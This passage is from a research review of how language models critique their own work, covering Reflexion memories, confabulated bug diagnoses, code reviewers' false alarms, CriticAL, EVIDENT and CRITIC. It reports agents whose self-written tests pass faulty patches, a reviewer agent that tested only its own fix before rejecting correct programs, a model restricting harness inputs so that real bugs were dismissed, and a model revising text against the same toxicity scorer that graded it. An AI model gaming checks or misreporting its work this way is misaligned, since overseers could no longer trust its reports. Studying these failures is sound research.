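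The program also leaves the model to work out why each action failed, and nobody checked whether the model's one-sentence explanations were true. The program misses mistakes that the environment doesn't report as failures. If the agent picks up a plate instead of a mug, the environment confirms the action like any other, and the list of failures stays empty.

### Other explanations for the rise from 0% to 86%

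The new prompt changed more than the evidence. It restated the task, including the target object, directly above the failures, and added an instruction to "Name the exact objects and locations" from the record. Either change could raise the mention rate without making any diagnosis more accurate. The prompt also removed the analysis from the agent's earlier plans and kept only the actions, which left less old text to copy and may account for some of the fall in RRR. The paper has no condition that restated the task and requested object names but listed no failures, which would have separated these effects.

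A second problem is that Dixit and colleagues did not rerun ordinary Reflexion with gpt-3.5-turbo, so the 0% comes from old logs and the 86% from new runs. They also chose the 16 tasks because the old reflections on them were repetitive. If some of that repetition was due to chance, it would have fallen on average in a second run even with the same prompt.

The intervention looks less necessary for gpt-4o-mini, which named the right object in every reflection with the ordinary prompt and no list of failures. Naming the object, writing something new and completing the task are evidently separate, though, because the model still repeated itself (average RRR 0.53) and solved no more tasks than an agent without memory. On one task, it wrote its reflections as numbered lists of advice, then entered planning text as commands for nine trials in a row, and the environment returned "Nothing happens"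 each time.

The count of solved tasks is harder to accept, because the paper counts all 16 original runs as unsolved within 10 trials but lists 10 or fewer "trials to solve" for 12 of them. The listed numbers add up to 121, which is also the number of reflections, so they may be counts of reflections. Since Reflexion stops after a success, a run with only two reflections probably succeeded on the third attempt. If the other short runs ended the same way, ordinary Reflexion solved 12 of these tasks within the limit, compared with 3 when the program listed the failures.

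The same ambiguity affects the paper's argument that bad memories cause harm. Two tasks took 7 and 8 trials in the original logs but only 1 without memory, and Dixit and colleagues conclude that the stored reflections misled the agent. Here they treat the listed numbers as the actual number of trials needed to solve each task. If that is right, the agent with memory also solved several tasks that the agent without memory never did, including one listed at 2 trials and another at 3.

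It would be odd for an agent to solve most of these tasks while every one of its reflections was about the wrong object. A labelling error might explain this. Dixit and colleagues took the target objects from the names of the game-file directories, and if those names did not match the old logs, correct reflections would look like confabulations. That would also fit the much higher rates in both sets of new reflections. This is a conjecture, and the paper does not describe checking for such an error, but anyone with the logs could do so by comparing each label with the task line in the corresponding record.

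Given these objections, the paper supports less than its headline figures imply. It shows that an agent can store a useless lesson and repeat it even when the record of its failure is in the prompt, and that a program can show the agent the relevant failure directly. It does not establish how much this improves the accuracy of the agent's diagnosis.

### Unit tests compared with other feedback

Dixit and colleagues attribute their results to how specific the feedback is. A unit test shows which input failed, but a bare "failed" doesn't identify the step that went wrong, so the model makes up a plausible explanation. In support, they report that 17% of memories were frozen on HumanEval, a set of Python problems on which the agent sees test results, compared with 32% on ALFWorld, 46% on HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles) and 82% on WebShop, a simulated online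 shop.

These percentages measure different things. The 46% for HotpotQA is the share of questions that the agent never answered correctly in seven trials, whether or not its reflections repeated. The paper also reports an "RRR" of 0.059 for HotpotQA, but this is the rate at which the agent corrected a wrong answer from one trial to the next. The paper then compares this rate with the 64% and 83% repetition rates for ALFWorld and WebShop, as if those were correction rates too.

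Even though HumanEval and ALFWorld are compared on the same measure, they differ in more than feedback. Writing a short function is a different task from carrying out 30 actions in a house, and the comparison includes only 23 coding problems. ALFWorld also replies to every action instead of giving only a pass or a fail. For WebShop, 121 of 218 reflections from frozen memories described what had gone wrong ("I clicked the wrong item") without giving a reason. Such reflections are uninformative but not necessarily false.

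When Dixit and colleagues tried their method on code, a program extracted the failing assertion and error type from the test output. They report that average RRR fell from 0.59 to 0.44 on the four HumanEval problems with frozen memories.

| HumanEval problem | RRR before | RRR after | New reflections | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 9 | no | no |
| 77 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 9 | yes | no |
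| 84 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0 | no | yes |
| 87 | 0.62 | 0.00 | 0 | yes | yes |

The agent solved the last two problems on the first attempt, before writing any reflections, so the new prompt did not cause their zeros. On the two problems where the agent did write reflections, repetition rose, and one of these problems went from solved to unsolved. All 18 new reflections mentioned the type of error, but the prompt had just supplied it. The experiment is too small to show that specific evidence makes diagnoses worse, but it doesn't support the claim that such evidence improves them.

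The agent also stayed stuck on Problem 32 despite having test results available. In the original logs, it wrote nine times that its search function failed to update its lower and upper bounds. It never identified the input that made the function run forever or explained why the bounds did not close in on the answer.

### Reflexion's own tests

The original Reflexion results are more favourable. Shinn and colleagues report that their ALFWorld agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials. An agent that retried after each failure without reflecting stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. In failed runs, that agent often believed it was holding an object it had never picked up. Reflection removed almost all of these cases, so reading the record must at least sometimes have helped the agent drop a false belief.

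Reflection did not help on WebShop, where Shinn and colleagues stopped a 100-task test after four trials because the agent showed no sign of improving and its reflections were unhelpful. On HotpotQA, reflections raised accuracy by 8 points more than showing the agent its latest failed attempt did, although in both cases the agent also learned whether its answer was right.

One experiment removed the tests and used the 50 hardest problems from a translation of HumanEval into Rust, a programming language whose compiler gives detailed error messages.

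| GPT-4 on 50 Rust problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 60% |
| Reflection without tests | 52% |
| Tests without written reflection | 60% |
| Tests and reflection | 68% |

Without tests, reflection did worse than a single attempt. Shinn and colleagues explain that the agent could no longer tell when a program was correct, so it kept editing and broke some that worked. This fits the results for unaided critics on other tasks. As with GPT-4's graph colourings, the tests may have helped mainly by telling the agent when to stop. Written reflection did improve the score once tests were available, but each 8-point difference is only four problems. Shinn and colleagues also did not check whether the reflections were true.

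The agent's self-written tests can pass faulty programs as well as fail correct ones. On HumanEval in Python, 1.4% of the programs that passed the agent's own tests were wrong. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, 16.3% were wrong, and Reflexion scored 77.1%, below GPT-4's 80.1% on its own. After a false pass, the agent submits the faulty program without writing a reflection.

Later work on tests that models write themselves found both problems again. *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (2025) reports that on HumanEval and MBPP, a program that failed the model's own tests was more often correct than wrong. When the program is correct, the model has to identify the test as faulty and leave the program unchanged.

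False passes remain common on larger tasks. *EGSS* (2026) tested coding agents on 500 software problems. The agent wrote and ran its own tests in 440 runs, and the final patch was still wrong in 157 of them (35.7%), which the study calls "self-deceptive debugging". This figure counts wrong patches rather than false statements, but it shows that a passing test guarantees little when the same agent wrote the program and chose what to test.

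### How often is the diagnosis wrong when the error message is available?

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, counted wrong diagnoses directly. They took 40 programs that GPT-4 had written for coding challenges and that had failed the supplied tests. GPT-4 received the problem, the program and an error message containing either a crash report or an input that produced the wrong output, then wrote two explanations of each failure. Sixteen human programmers together also wrote two explanations per program, so GPT-4 and the programmers each produced 80 explanations.

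| | GPT-4 | Human programmers |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously inaccurate explanations | 32 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Explanations expressing uncertainty | 0 of 80 | 7 of 80 |
| Repairs that passed all tests | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4 was therefore wrong in 40% of its explanations and never expressed uncertainty. These errors count as confabulated feedback, and they occurred even though the prompt included external evidence of the failure. The true rate may be higher, because Olausson and colleagues marked an explanation as inaccurate only if it was obviously so "at a cursory glance".

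GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs for each explanation, whether the explanation came from a human or from GPT-4, so the difference in success came from the explanations. The relative difference was largest on the hardest problems, where repairs succeeded 14.7% of the time after a human explanation and 3.7% after GPT-4's. Accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the difference, because the human programmers were also slightly more likely to suggest large changes to the program.

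In the study, GPT-4 often misdiagnosed the failures even when it had the error message. It might have done worse without the message, but the study did not test this.

No later study repeats this count with the same design and newer models. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) reports the nearest, a small human study. Twelve participants judged 24 explanations that gpt-5-mini wrote for eight software bugs, with the code, the failing test, the error message and other material in its prompt. Participants compared the explanations with a short description of the real cause, and in 91% of their judgements they found that the explanation identified the problem correctly. This looks far better than GPT-4's result, but each bug lay within a single function and was easy to reproduce, while GPT-4 had to explain its own failures on competition-style problems. The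 study doesn't separate the effect of a newer model from that of easier bugs or fuller evidence.

The main experiment by Porbeck and colleagues comes closer to testing the effect of the evidence itself. They gave three models 93 combinations of material about 12 bugs and scored each explanation from 0 to 6. For DeepSeek-V3.2, adding the failing test to a pair or trio of items raised the score by 0.8 to 1.0 points, and adding the code raised it by 1.0 to 1.2. Adding the function's written description lowered it by about half a point. The code and the test also raised Grok-4.1-fast's scores.

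The third model, gpt-5-mini, did not follow this pattern. It averaged 1.6 points when given only the error message and 1.4 when given everything, although participants in the human study were mostly satisfied with the explanations it wrote when given everything. The six points also cover readability, brevity and the number of references to the code, so a higher score doesn't always mean a more accurate explanation. For example, an explanation earns the "contextual adequacy" point by mentioning at least two line numbers or function names, even if it gets the cause wrong.

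A bad explanation can also be worse than none. In one part of the experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired 50% of the bugs with no explanation, 89% with an explanation scored in the top quarter, and 34% with one scored in the bottom quarter. Bugs that are easier to explain may also be easier to fix, which would account for some of the gap between the top and bottom quarters.

### Raw test results and written critiques

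If a model's explanation is often wrong, it might be better to pass on the test result alone. In *FeedbackEval*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) had five models repair 572 faulty Python programs after different kinds of feedback. On average, the models repaired 57.9% after seeing the test results, 53.1% after being told only that the code was wrong, and 48.8% after reading a critique that another model, GPT-4o-mini, had written without seeing the correct solution.

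In one example, a program called a function with too many arguments. The test output included a traceback (a list of the calls that led to the crash) that pointed to the mismatch, and when the model was given this output, it removed the extra argument. When it was given the written critique, which was about the handling of encryption keys and hash functions, it added code to catch errors and left the extra argument in place.

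Lalonde, Keddache and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair*, repeated part of this experiment with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 394 of the tasks. Test results again did best in Python, with 60.4% and 66.6% repaired. The written critique did about 7 points worse than the bare notice for both models. Because the replication reused the original critiques, it confirmed how models respond to those texts but didn't test how often models write bad ones.

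Lalonde and colleagues did not find the advantage of test results in Java. On 50 Java programs with logical errors, the bare notice did at least as well as the test output, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini had converted the Java tests from simple pass-or-fail scripts into a standard testing format, and Lalonde and colleagues suggest that the output of these tests may have been less informative. The bugs also came from a language model and may have been easy for a similar model to recognise.

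Neither experiment includes a critic that can see the test results when it writes its comments, so the experiments can't show whether the results would have made the critiques more accurate. They do suggest that a critique written without the results can be worse than no explanation.

Newer models make good use of raw error messages. Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, returned the error message to seven models for up to four rounds of repair, and every model improved, by 4.9 to 17.1 points on HumanEval and 16 to 30 points on MBPP. The models repaired about 77% of name errors, in which a program refers to something undefined, but only about 45% of failed assertions, where the cause is much less clear from the error message. This pattern is consistent with diagnosis being the hard part, though Arimbur measured only repairs and judged them with the same tests that had supplied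 the feedback.

A test can also point the model to the wrong place. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of bugs introduced by updates to existing software, attributes 44% of failed repairs to a wrong diagnosis. In one case, the name of the test suggested that an input had been left unclosed. The model concentrated on the line that closed the input, deleting it or adding a condition around it, and missed the real cause.

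### Finding the step that failed

A longer record gives an agent more evidence, but also more places to search for the fault. Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *BenchTrace*, tested this with 1,821 recorded attempts at six kinds of task, including ALFWorld. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B received the full record of each attempt and had to say whether it contained a failure worth correcting, where the failure occurred and what caused it. Each model got all three right in fewer than 30% of cases.

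Noticing that something had gone wrong was easy, with about 94% correct, but finding the place and the cause was much harder. Even when the experimenters told GPT-4.1 which steps contained the failure, it chose the right category of mistake only 56% of the time. Its free-text explanations did better, averaging 0.75 out of 1 from a model acting as judge. Some answers marked wrong may be near misses, because the predicted steps had to overlap closely with the reference. The reference is also open to dispute, because the two models that wrote the first labels often disagreed about the type of mistake. A human expert then resolved the conflicts over the main failures.

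Selecting evidence better can help a model find the decisive mistake in a failed attempt. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested a filter that removes irrelevant parts of the record before the model looks for that mistake. The filter improved all six search methods the study paired it with. The best combination identified the right step only 50.0% of the time, up from 41.9% without the filter. This result supports the idea behind Dixit and colleagues' program more firmly than their own experiment does, because it compares the same method with and without the filter and scores the answer against the actual failing step. In *DENSE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also condense the record into feedback with supporting observations, but they judge that feedback by whether the next attempt succeeds.

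Finding the right step also has limited use if the agent gets the cause wrong. Huang, Cheng and colleagues returned agents to situations where they could repeat an earlier mistake and recorded how often they avoided it. For errors confined to a single step, agents avoided the mistake 48.5% of the time when the model had diagnosed the earlier failure correctly in every respect. The published counts imply a rate of about 21% when the model had found the right step but named the wrong cause, well below the average of about 38%. Some mistakes may be easier both to diagnose and to avoid, so these figures do not prove that a wrong cause misleads the agent.

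*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a false reflection can influence thousands of later decisions if an agent runs for weeks. It describes a common proposal for making memory safer, which is to require the agent to cite specific past events for each lesson. To store "API X is unreliable", for example, the agent would have to cite three occasions on which the API failed. This should make it harder to store a lesson based on nothing. But the agent could cite three real failures and still misdiagnose them. If it had sent a badly formed request each time, the citations alone would not reveal that the API was working properly.

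## Does a reviewer that can run checks raise fewer false alarms?

Giving a reviewer test results to read reduces its false alarms slightly. In a controlled experiment with six current models, this lowered the share of correct programs that the reviewers rejected by 1.5 percentage points. The reduction is larger when separate code discards any complaint that fails a check, regardless of how the model interprets the result.

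### OpenAI's code reviewer

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, writes and reviews software changes. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that the same underlying model does both tasks, so Codex's review of its own code is a self-critique.

When GPT-5 reviewed only the diff (the lines that a change adds or removes), it found many important faults but also raised many false alarms. When it could also see all of the project's code and run code, it caught more critical faults and raised fewer false alarms. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), the launch page for the trained reviewer, reports these results. Experienced engineers rated the correctness and importance of review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects.

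Because OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, we can't tell from the comparison what either did alone. Reading more code could account for much of the change. A reviewer that sees only the diff might report that a new function never checks its input, when another file already contains the check. It can drop that complaint after opening the other file, without running any code. GPT-5-Codex, a version OpenAI trained specifically for code review, did better still, but its training adds a third change to the comparison.

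Instructions also affect how many false alarms a reviewer raises. When Trębacz and colleagues asked a reviewer for only the most critical and certain faults, it became more precise but missed more real faults. Stricter standards alone don't explain the gain from the tools, because GPT-5 also caught more critical faults with them.

The engineers' ratings are uncertain. In a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz (2025) said that even experienced engineers find it hard to judge a comment on code they don't maintain. More than once, she thought a comment on her own code was wrong and found only after an hour's work that it was right.

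Figures from everyday use are also inconclusive. Codex comments on 36% of the changes it wrote entirely by itself, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. These last two rates don't measure precision, because an author may alter sound code after a false comment or put off fixing a real fault.

### When a comment is worth making

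Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to comment only when the expected benefit outweighs the cost of checking the comment and the damage from a false alarm. In shorter notation than theirs, the value of a comment is

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is the cost it saves if it is correct, *V* is the cost of having a person verify it, and *F* is the damage if it is a false alarm. The value is positive when

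*p* > (*V* + *F*) / (*S* + *F*).

Suppose that verifying a review comment takes 10 minutes, and that a false alarm also does harm equivalent to losing another 10 minutes, through distraction and lost trust. A comment that would save an hour of debugging is then worth making if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. A comment that would save only 12 minutes needs a 91% chance. A comment that would save less than 10 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

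A reviewer that follows this rule therefore deliberately withholds some real faults. They don't want the same rule for the automated checks used while training a model to write code, where they accept false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible.

Running code can raise *p* by exposing wrong complaints, and it can lower *V* if the comment comes with a failing input that the developer can rerun. If verification takes 2 minutes instead of 10, the threshold for the one-hour bug falls from 29% to 17%. The reviewer should then make some comments it would previously have held back, so better evidence could increase the number of false alarms while making each one quicker to dismiss.

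### Showing the reviewer test results

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, isolated the effect of test results more directly. Six models from six companies judged 1,036 short Python and Java programs, 424 of them labelled correct. Each model had to say whether a program met its written requirement and, if it didn't, explain the fault and supply a fix. The models did this with and without the results of running the examples in the requirement. Each result gave the value the program returned, the expected value and whether they matched.

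The reviewers rejected 16.0% of correct programs without the results and 14.4% with them. They also accepted slightly fewer faulty programs, so they had not simply become more lenient. Two stronger models that Farrag added later did not improve with the results.

| Reviewers | Change in false alarms with test results (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Six models | −1.5 | −2.7 to −0.4 |
| Six models, corrected labels | −0.4 | −1.4 to 0.5 |
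| Claude Opus 5.5 | +2.4 | 0.8 to 3.9 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 0.0 | −2.0 to 2.0 |

The rise for Claude Opus 5.5 may be partly an artefact, because some of its answers with test results came through different software. Among the answers that came through the same software, the rise was 1.3 points and the interval included zero.

The corrected labels in the second row come from a search for inputs that would break programs labeled correct. Farrag concentrated on programs that a reviewer had rejected and found real defects in 79 programs that had passed an earlier audit. Some were Java translations that failed when a number grew too large for its type. With the corrected labels, the reviewers rejected only 5.9% of correct programs even without test results. Many of the apparent false alarms were therefore justified rejections, though the corrected rate may be slightly too low because Farrag checked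 accepted programs less closely.

Seeing the example results changed 96 verdicts on correct programs from rejection to acceptance and 57 from acceptance to rejection. Some of these changes were probably chance, since repeating an identical request changed 2.6% of verdicts. The examples may have made so little difference because passing them doesn't disprove a complaint about some other input. They were also printed in the requirement, so a capable reviewer could work through them by hand.

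More decisive evidence may reduce false alarms more. Farrag describes an experiment by Guo and colleagues in which six reviewers received a benchmark's official test results instead of unchecked evidence. Five of them then rejected fewer acceptable patches, and two judged every patch correctly. Official tests usually determine which patches a benchmark counts as acceptable, so showing reviewers the results comes close to giving them the answer. In a study by Zhan and colleagues that Farrag also cites, telling two models that all tests had passed made no significant difference.

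### A reviewer that ran the wrong program

A reviewer that can run code may not use it to test its own complaints. Farrag also gave 300 of the Python programs to Codex, running GPT-6.2 Astra, with permission to execute them. Codex accepted none of the 157 faulty programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2%).

The agent ran commands in 171 of the 300 reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the program under review with its own fix and ran only the fix. It ran the original program as given just once. To test its complaint, the agent would have had to run the original on the input it expected to fail, because a working fix does not show that the original was broken.

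All 171 reviews in which the agent used commands ended in a rejection, which suggests that it had usually decided to reject the program before it ran anything. The six reviewers without tools rejected an average of 8.8% of the correct programs in this set, but this comparison does not show that tools caused more false alarms, because the agent also used a different model. GPT-6 Luna, from the same company as the agent's model, rejected 16.8% without tools. Some of the agent's 26 rejections of these programs may also have been justified, because the figures use the labels from before the second round of corrections.

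### Letting a test overrule the complaint

The reviewing task and the programs in Farrag's experiment come from Jin and Chen's *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). They found that five models often rejected correct programs, and more often when also asked to explain and fix any fault. Their remedy was a filter that uses the reviewer's proposed fix to test its complaint.

The filter runs the original program and the fix on the same tests and on extra generated inputs. If both give the same output every time, the fix has made no detectable difference, and the filter reverses the rejection. It also reverses the rejection if the fix fails where the original program works, and the reviewer plays no part in either decision.

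In Jin and Chen's experiments, the filter cut the rejection rate for correct programs from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs, a set of small algorithms with known bugs. They also report a drop from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, but Farrag found that the released code for that benchmark defined its tests but never ran them.

When Farrag reran the filter with the newer reviewers and working tests, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs. This cut the false rejection rate by 3.9 points, from 12.5% to 8.6%. Showing the reviewers test results had cut it by only 1.3 to 2.3 points on the same three benchmarks. The filter worked equally well when its only tests were the examples in the requirement, so it did not depend on hidden information.

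Many of the rejections that the filter left in place were sound. In 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct original program gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement allowed that input in 64 of these cases, and it supported the fix's output in 57 of them and the original program's in 2. The filter reversed 30 of the 58 rejections of programs in which the later search found no defect.

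The filter also overturned 11 correct rejections of faulty programs, which raised the share of faulty programs accepted from 0.8% to 1.2%. This can happen when a reviewer correctly detects a bug but writes a fix that doesn't repair it, because the filter then discards the correct verdict along with the bad fix.

### Testing a criticism before making it

The filter acts after the reviewer has written its complaint. CriticAL (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) instead makes the language model state its complaint as a calculation first. The system is designed to find ways in which a scientist's statistical model fails to match the data.

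Suppose a statistical model predicts the level of radon, a radioactive gas, in houses. The language model reads the statistical model's code and a description of the dataset, then proposes a flaw by writing a short Python function that turns a dataset into a single number, called a test statistic. For example, the function might calculate how much more the readings vary in basements than on the first floor. The language model has not yet seen the data or the statistical model's predictions.

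A program then uses the statistical model to generate many artificial datasets and calculates the statistic for each one. These values form the null distribution, the range of results to expect if the model describes the data correctly. The program calculates the same statistic on the real data and finds how often the artificial datasets match or exceed it:

*p* = (number of artificial datasets with *T*(*Y*ᵢ) ≥ *T*(*Y*)) / *m*

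Here *T* is the statistic, *Y* the real data, *Y*ᵢ an artificial dataset and *m* the number of artificial datasets. If 3 of 1,000 artificial datasets reach the value in the real data, *p* is 0.003, and the mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance. The test detects only unusually high values. If the real value is unusually low, *p* is close to 1 and the proposed criticism fails, unless the function also turns low values into high scores.

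Only statistics with a small enough *p*-value become criticism. The language model then receives the function and its *p*-value and explains the problem in words.

In the false-alarm experiment below, CriticAL proposes 24 statistics for each model, which creates a problem of its own. If each has a 5% chance of looking significant by luck and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one does is

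1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71.

A critic that counted every result below 5% as a flaw would therefore find fault with 71% of good models. CriticAL applies the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of checks. A result must then fall below 0.05/24, or about 0.2%, to count as a flaw, and the chance of any false alarm returns to just under 5%. The correction also keeps this chance below 5% when checks overlap, as they would if several statistics measured variation in similar ways, but it then misses more real flaws than necessary.

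### What the radon experiment shows

Li and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which the radon level depended on uranium in the soil and on the floor where someone took the reading. They added two irrelevant variables, county and soil type. The model being critiqued included uranium but left out the floor.

CriticAL wrote 20 critiques, of which 5 passed at a threshold of 1%. Four of these correctly reported that radon varies by floor. The fifth correctly reported that the model got the range of values wrong, but didn't identify the missing variable.

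A second critic, which had no significance test, also wrote 20 critiques. It received the data and the statistical model's predictions and was asked to identify discrepancies. Its critiques recommended generic extensions, and the language model that revised the statistical model in response often added every available variable, including irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues describe these critiques as hallucinated, but their evidence is mainly the variables added in the revisions, and they don't count false statements in the critiques.

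The critic without the test saw more evidence than CriticAL's language model, which never saw the data. CriticAL's advantage came from a program that checked each proposed flaw against the data and discarded those that failed the check. The comparison uses only one artificial dataset, but it separates the effect of reading evidence from the effect of having to pass a test based on it.

A larger experiment measured false alarms directly. Li and colleagues paired artificial data either with the model that produced it or with a deliberately flawed one, such as a Gaussian model for data with more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. They generated 20 new datasets for each pair. When the model was correct, CriticAL falsely reported a flaw about as often as the chosen threshold allowed.

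In this experiment, Li and colleagues compared CriticAL with two fixed statistics, the mean and the variance, rather than with an unaided language model. CriticAL found more real flaws at every false alarm rate, so its language model evidently chose more informative statistics. For the data with extreme values, for example, it proposed a measure of how heavy the tails are. But the significance test sets the limit on false alarms, so a language model that chose statistics badly would face the same limit and find fewer flaws.

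The statistical test doesn't check the language model's explanation for a mismatch. In one critique, the children's test scores had a different skew from the statistical model's predictions, and the language model wrote that the assumption of normally distributed scores might be wrong. The low *p*-value is evidence of the mismatch but not of that cause, since leaving out an important variable can also produce skewed data.

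A strict threshold also screens out some real flaws. When Li and colleagues used CriticAL to improve existing models, they relaxed the threshold to 15% after correction, because weaker discrepancies might still lead to a better model.

### Who makes the final decision

The clearest comparison between informing a model and overruling it comes from a study of bug warnings in Android. Static analysers, which look for errors in code without running it, produce many false warnings. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to try to dismiss the false ones among 200 warnings about Android's hardware drivers, 40 of which pointed to real bugs. The model judged another program's warnings about human-written code, so the study tests how to use evidence but not self-critique.

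One of the bugs shows how convincing a false all-clear can be. The code checks that a count is at most 16 and then writes that many values into a list with 16 places, so it looks safe. However, a negative count also passes the check. The program then copies the count from a 64-bit variable into a 32-bit one, which turns −(2³² − 17) into 17, so it can write past the end of the list. An earlier language-model filter and a manual review had both missed this bug.

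In the EVIDENT system, the language model writes a harness, a small program that sets up the conditions needed to analyse the suspicious code. A second, more precise analyser then examines the harness. EVIDENT dismisses a warning only if this analyser proves that the error can't occur there, so the language model doesn't judge the warning itself.

The comparison systems let the language model decide. BugLens, an earlier system by some of the same researchers, gives the model relevant code and a structured way to reason about it. Codex could search the full Android kernel source code. In a further test, GPT-5.5 received EVIDENT's own harnesses and the analyser's results but made the final decision itself.

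| Method, all with GPT-5.5 | Who decides | False warnings dismissed, of 160 | Real bugs dismissed, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BugLens | model | 127 | 14 |
| Codex | model | 124 | 18 |
| Codex, told to avoid dismissing real bugs | model | 123 | 11 |
| EVIDENT's evidence | model | 98 | 4 |
| EVIDENT | analyser | 102 | 0 |

The last two rows use the same evidence and differ only in whether the analyser or the model decides which warnings to dismiss. The model dismissed four real bugs that the analyser had kept, and it dismissed four fewer false warnings. For three of those bugs, it made mistakes about how C handles integers. For the fourth, it classified the operation as safe despite the analyser's warning.

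Even so, the evidence probably helped the model. It dismissed 4 real bugs when it could see the analyser's results, compared with 11 to 18 in the other systems, where it worked from the warning and the source code. Those systems differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't isolate the benefit of the evidence.

The power to overrule also had a drawback. EVIDENT left 58 false warnings for people to inspect, and its overall accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 76.5% for BugLens. Accuracy weights missed bugs and false warnings equally, which suits few users of security software. EVIDENT dismissed no real bugs in 40 cases, but that is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%.

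### What needs proof, and who sets the test

Whether checks reduce false alarms depends on when the reviewer needs evidence. CriticAL requires evidence before it reports a fault, which limits false alarms but causes it to miss more real faults. EVIDENT requires evidence before it dismisses a reported fault, so it misses fewer real ones but keeps more false alarms. On graph colouring, the sound verifier checked GPT-4's answer rather than its criticism, so GPT-4 could reach a correct colouring while its criticism remained false.

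To catch confabulated feedback, a check has to test the claim the critic actually makes. CriticAL comes closer to this than a failing unit test does because it tests the specific discrepancy the language model proposed, but it doesn't check the explanation of that discrepancy.

A model can also weaken a reliable check if it writes what is checked. Li and colleagues tested a version of EVIDENT in which GPT-5.5 chose the input values for the harness and nothing validated its choices. The analyser then dismissed nine real bugs. In eight of them, the model had restricted an input to a range that seemed reasonable, such as 0 to 16 for a count that an attacker could make negative. The analyser correctly proved that the error couldn't occur within that range, but the original program had no such limit.

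The full system therefore makes the harness cover every value the input's type allows and checks that the analysis reaches the suspicious code. EVIDENT dismissed one real bug with the wider inputs alone and none with the additional checks. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these checks cover only selected kinds of mistake, so a harness could still hide a bug in some other way.

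## Do retrieved documents and required citations reduce invented criticism?

Retrieved documents help a critic when they contain the facts that settle the point, but few experiments have measured whether retrieval makes the criticism more truthful. Most experiments score the revised answer instead. A 2026 study of automated peer review rated evidence and false claims separately. Its system cited far more evidence than an earlier automated reviewer but scored only slightly better at avoiding false claims.

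### How CRITIC checks an answer

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) is an early design for criticism backed by a search engine. The model first answers a question from memory. The next prompt includes "What's the problem with the above answer?" and worked examples of how to check whether an answer is plausible and true. To check whether its answer is true, the model writes a search query, and a program returns up to 400 characters from the top Google result. The model comments on this text and can search again. The comments and search results form the critique, which the model reads before writing a new answer. The cycle runs until the answer stops changing, up to three times.

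In one example, the model had to name the screenwriter credited on *Evolution* who also co-wrote a film starring Nicolas Cage and Téa Leoni. In its draft, it identified the second film as *The Family Man* and answered David Diamond. The first search returned a passage crediting both Diamond and David Weissman with work on the screenplay of *Evolution*, and the second linked both men to *The Family Man*. After a critique that the answer needed "major revision", the model changed it to Weissman.

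Gou and colleagues present this as a successful correction of a factual error, because the reference answer is Weissman. But according to the retrieved text, Diamond fits the question equally well, so the critic rejected a supported answer even though it had the right documents.

In another of the paper's successes, the question was whether the singer-songwriter Badly Drawn Boy or the band Wolf Alice has more instruments per person. The search returned a list of Badly Drawn Boy's backing musicians, most with one instrument each. The critic misread this list as a ratio of four instruments to one person, but the revised answer still matched the reference answer. In a third example, the critic correctly found that a county's chief fire officer had left, and it identified his successor, but the revised answer scored badly because the reference answer was out of date.

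The paper also includes a failure caused by a false alarm. The model was asked for the city of the conference in which the Tennessee Volunteers play football. Its draft answer was Birmingham, and the search confirmed that the conference has its headquarters there. The critic still objected that this answered a different question, and the model changed the answer to Knoxville, where the university is.

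### CRITIC's scores with and without tools

Gou and colleagues also tested CRITIC on maths problems, with a Python interpreter as the tool, and on making text less offensive, with Perspective API, a Google service that scores text for toxicity. The results below are for ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) in early 2023, so they are weak evidence of how much current models need these tools.

| Task | First output | Revised with the tool | Revised without it |
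|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigNQ (factual questions) | 64.3 | 74.9 | 67.3 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 79.2 | 81.7 | 79.9 |
| HotpotQA (factual questions) | 42.8 | 52.9 | 46.1 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 72.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| SVAMP (maths) | 82.0 | 83.3 | 82.0 |
| TabMWP (maths with tables) | 75.0 | 89.0 | 87.0 |
| Chance of toxic text (lower is better) | 19.2% | 4.0% | 22.3% |

Scores for factual questions measure how closely the answer's wording matches the reference, and maths scores are the percentage of correct answers. Search helped on all three sets of factual questions. On maths, the model scored only one or two points higher with the interpreter than without it. On toxicity, the same service supplied the feedback and the final score, so the model was revising its text to do better on the measure used to evaluate it.

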